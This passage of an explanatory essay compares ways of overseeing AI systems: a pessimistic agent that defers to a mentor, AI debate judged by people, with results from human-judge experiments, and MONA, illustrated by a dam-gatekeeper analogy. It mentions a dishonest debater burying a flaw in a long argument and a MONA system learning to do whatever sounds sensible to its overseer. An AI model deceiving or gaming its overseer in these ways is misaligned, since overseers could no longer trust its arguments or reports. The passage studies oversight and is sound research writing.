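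The mentor therefore needs to act safely, but she doesn't have to be able to explain why her way is safe. Cohen and Hutter say that a mentor might not recognise a dangerous series of actions, but that people could trust her not to take it by accident, because the series is so complicated. For example, a gatekeeper at a dam might always open the gates one at a time because her predecessor did. If opening them together would crack the dam, her habit would protect the town even though she had never heard of the danger.

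The guarantee has limits. No computer could run the agent in a realistic world, and the proofs assume that the true model is among those the agent starts with. The mentor can still cause a disaster herself, and she may be most likely to do so when the agent hands her control during a storm unlike any she has seen. Actions she might take individually can also add up to a pattern she wouldn't produce. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, but heads earns more reward. However pessimistic the agent is, it will choose heads more than half the time in the long run. Similarly, a gatekeeper might leave a small gate open on about half of all dry nights, for no particular reason. If a full lake earned more reward, the agent could shut that gate on most nights, and the lake would be nearly full for much more of the year than if she controlled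 the gate.

### Settling one disputed claim

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges, in the hope that the debaters will narrow their disagreement to something the judge can settle. Suppose one system argues that releasing 500 is enough, and the other objects that too much of the water will come on the first day. The first denies this. The second replies that the river gauge already reads 1,000, and the first says it reads 700. The judge checks the gauge and, if it reads 1,000, rejects the proposal to release 500.

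The judge may reach the right verdict without knowing how the lake rises, because she checks only one step and relies on the debaters to have challenged any other bad step. For example, if an inflow of 1,000 on the first day didn't threaten the dam, the first system should have said so instead of arguing about the gauge. A computer that checks a formal proof, by contrast, goes through every step.

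That reliance may be misplaced. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that the simple form of debate assumes both systems will really oppose each other. Irving and colleagues also assumed it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. But a dishonest debater might give an argument with so many steps that its opponent can't find the flawed one.

Experiments with human judges have been moderately encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3%. With debate, the human judges were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

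Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people, using questions on scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true claim and a false one. Most then read a debate in which each side made three short statements, and chose again. Others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two claims. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic.

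| What people did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Voted, with confident people counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Reading a debate and both kinds of voting produced statistically significant improvements. The adviser's lack of effect matters because most overseers are in the same position, with one system arguing for its own proposal. Even after a debate, 42% of individual judges were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The judges also had to decide which side sounded right, which is different from checking a gauge.

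The experiment with a related question comes closest to testing understanding. A judge might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, then say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Judges' final score on the related question was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues think the benefit of debate carried over, because the score was almost the same as for judges who answered the question they had read about. But a judge could also get the second question right just by having learned that supersonic airliners existed, so the result is weak evidence that judges came away understanding the subject.

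People's confidence somewhat predicted their accuracy. Across the debate experiments, 61% of judgements were correct, rising to 74% among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Group discussion after the debate didn't help. Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop wasn't statistically significant.

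These judges faced one true and one false statement each time, whereas an overseer's system is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging with help from an AI system they knew was mostly but not always correct, and finds that it isn't easy to give them useful assistance. Oversight may also be harder with stronger systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that in an earlier comparison of four oversight games, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success in all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

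### The same overseer in four jobs

The designs ask for different things from the person they depend on:

| Design | Her part | What she needs | What she can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agent | Would rate each action if asked | The agent's relevant knowledge, and the judgement to use it | Understanding it today, if she would after reflection |
| MONA | Forecasts how useful each step will be | Enough understanding to see the point of a good step | Seeing what actually happens next |
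| Pessimistic agent | Acts when the agent hands over | Skill at acting safely | Being able to say why her actions are safe |
| Debate | Picks the winner | The ability to check the disputed claim | Understanding the rest of the argument |

An overseer who has heard only "Release 500 or the dam overtops" could judge the debate about the gauge well. As a mentor, she could be anywhere from excellent to disastrous, depending on how long she had worked the gates. She would do worst as the overseer of a MONA system, because she couldn't tell a useful release from a wasteful one, and the system would learn to do whatever sounded sensible to her.

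The choice between the town and the farms is harder to delegate. A rating or a forecast already includes her opinion of how bad it is to flood someone's fields, and a mentor's habits may include her predecessor's. In a debate, no gauge could settle the question. A debater arguing against a release of 560 could strengthen their case by mentioning the workers asleep in the barn, and the judge could send somebody to look, but even after the workers had left, she would still have to decide whether to flood the fields.
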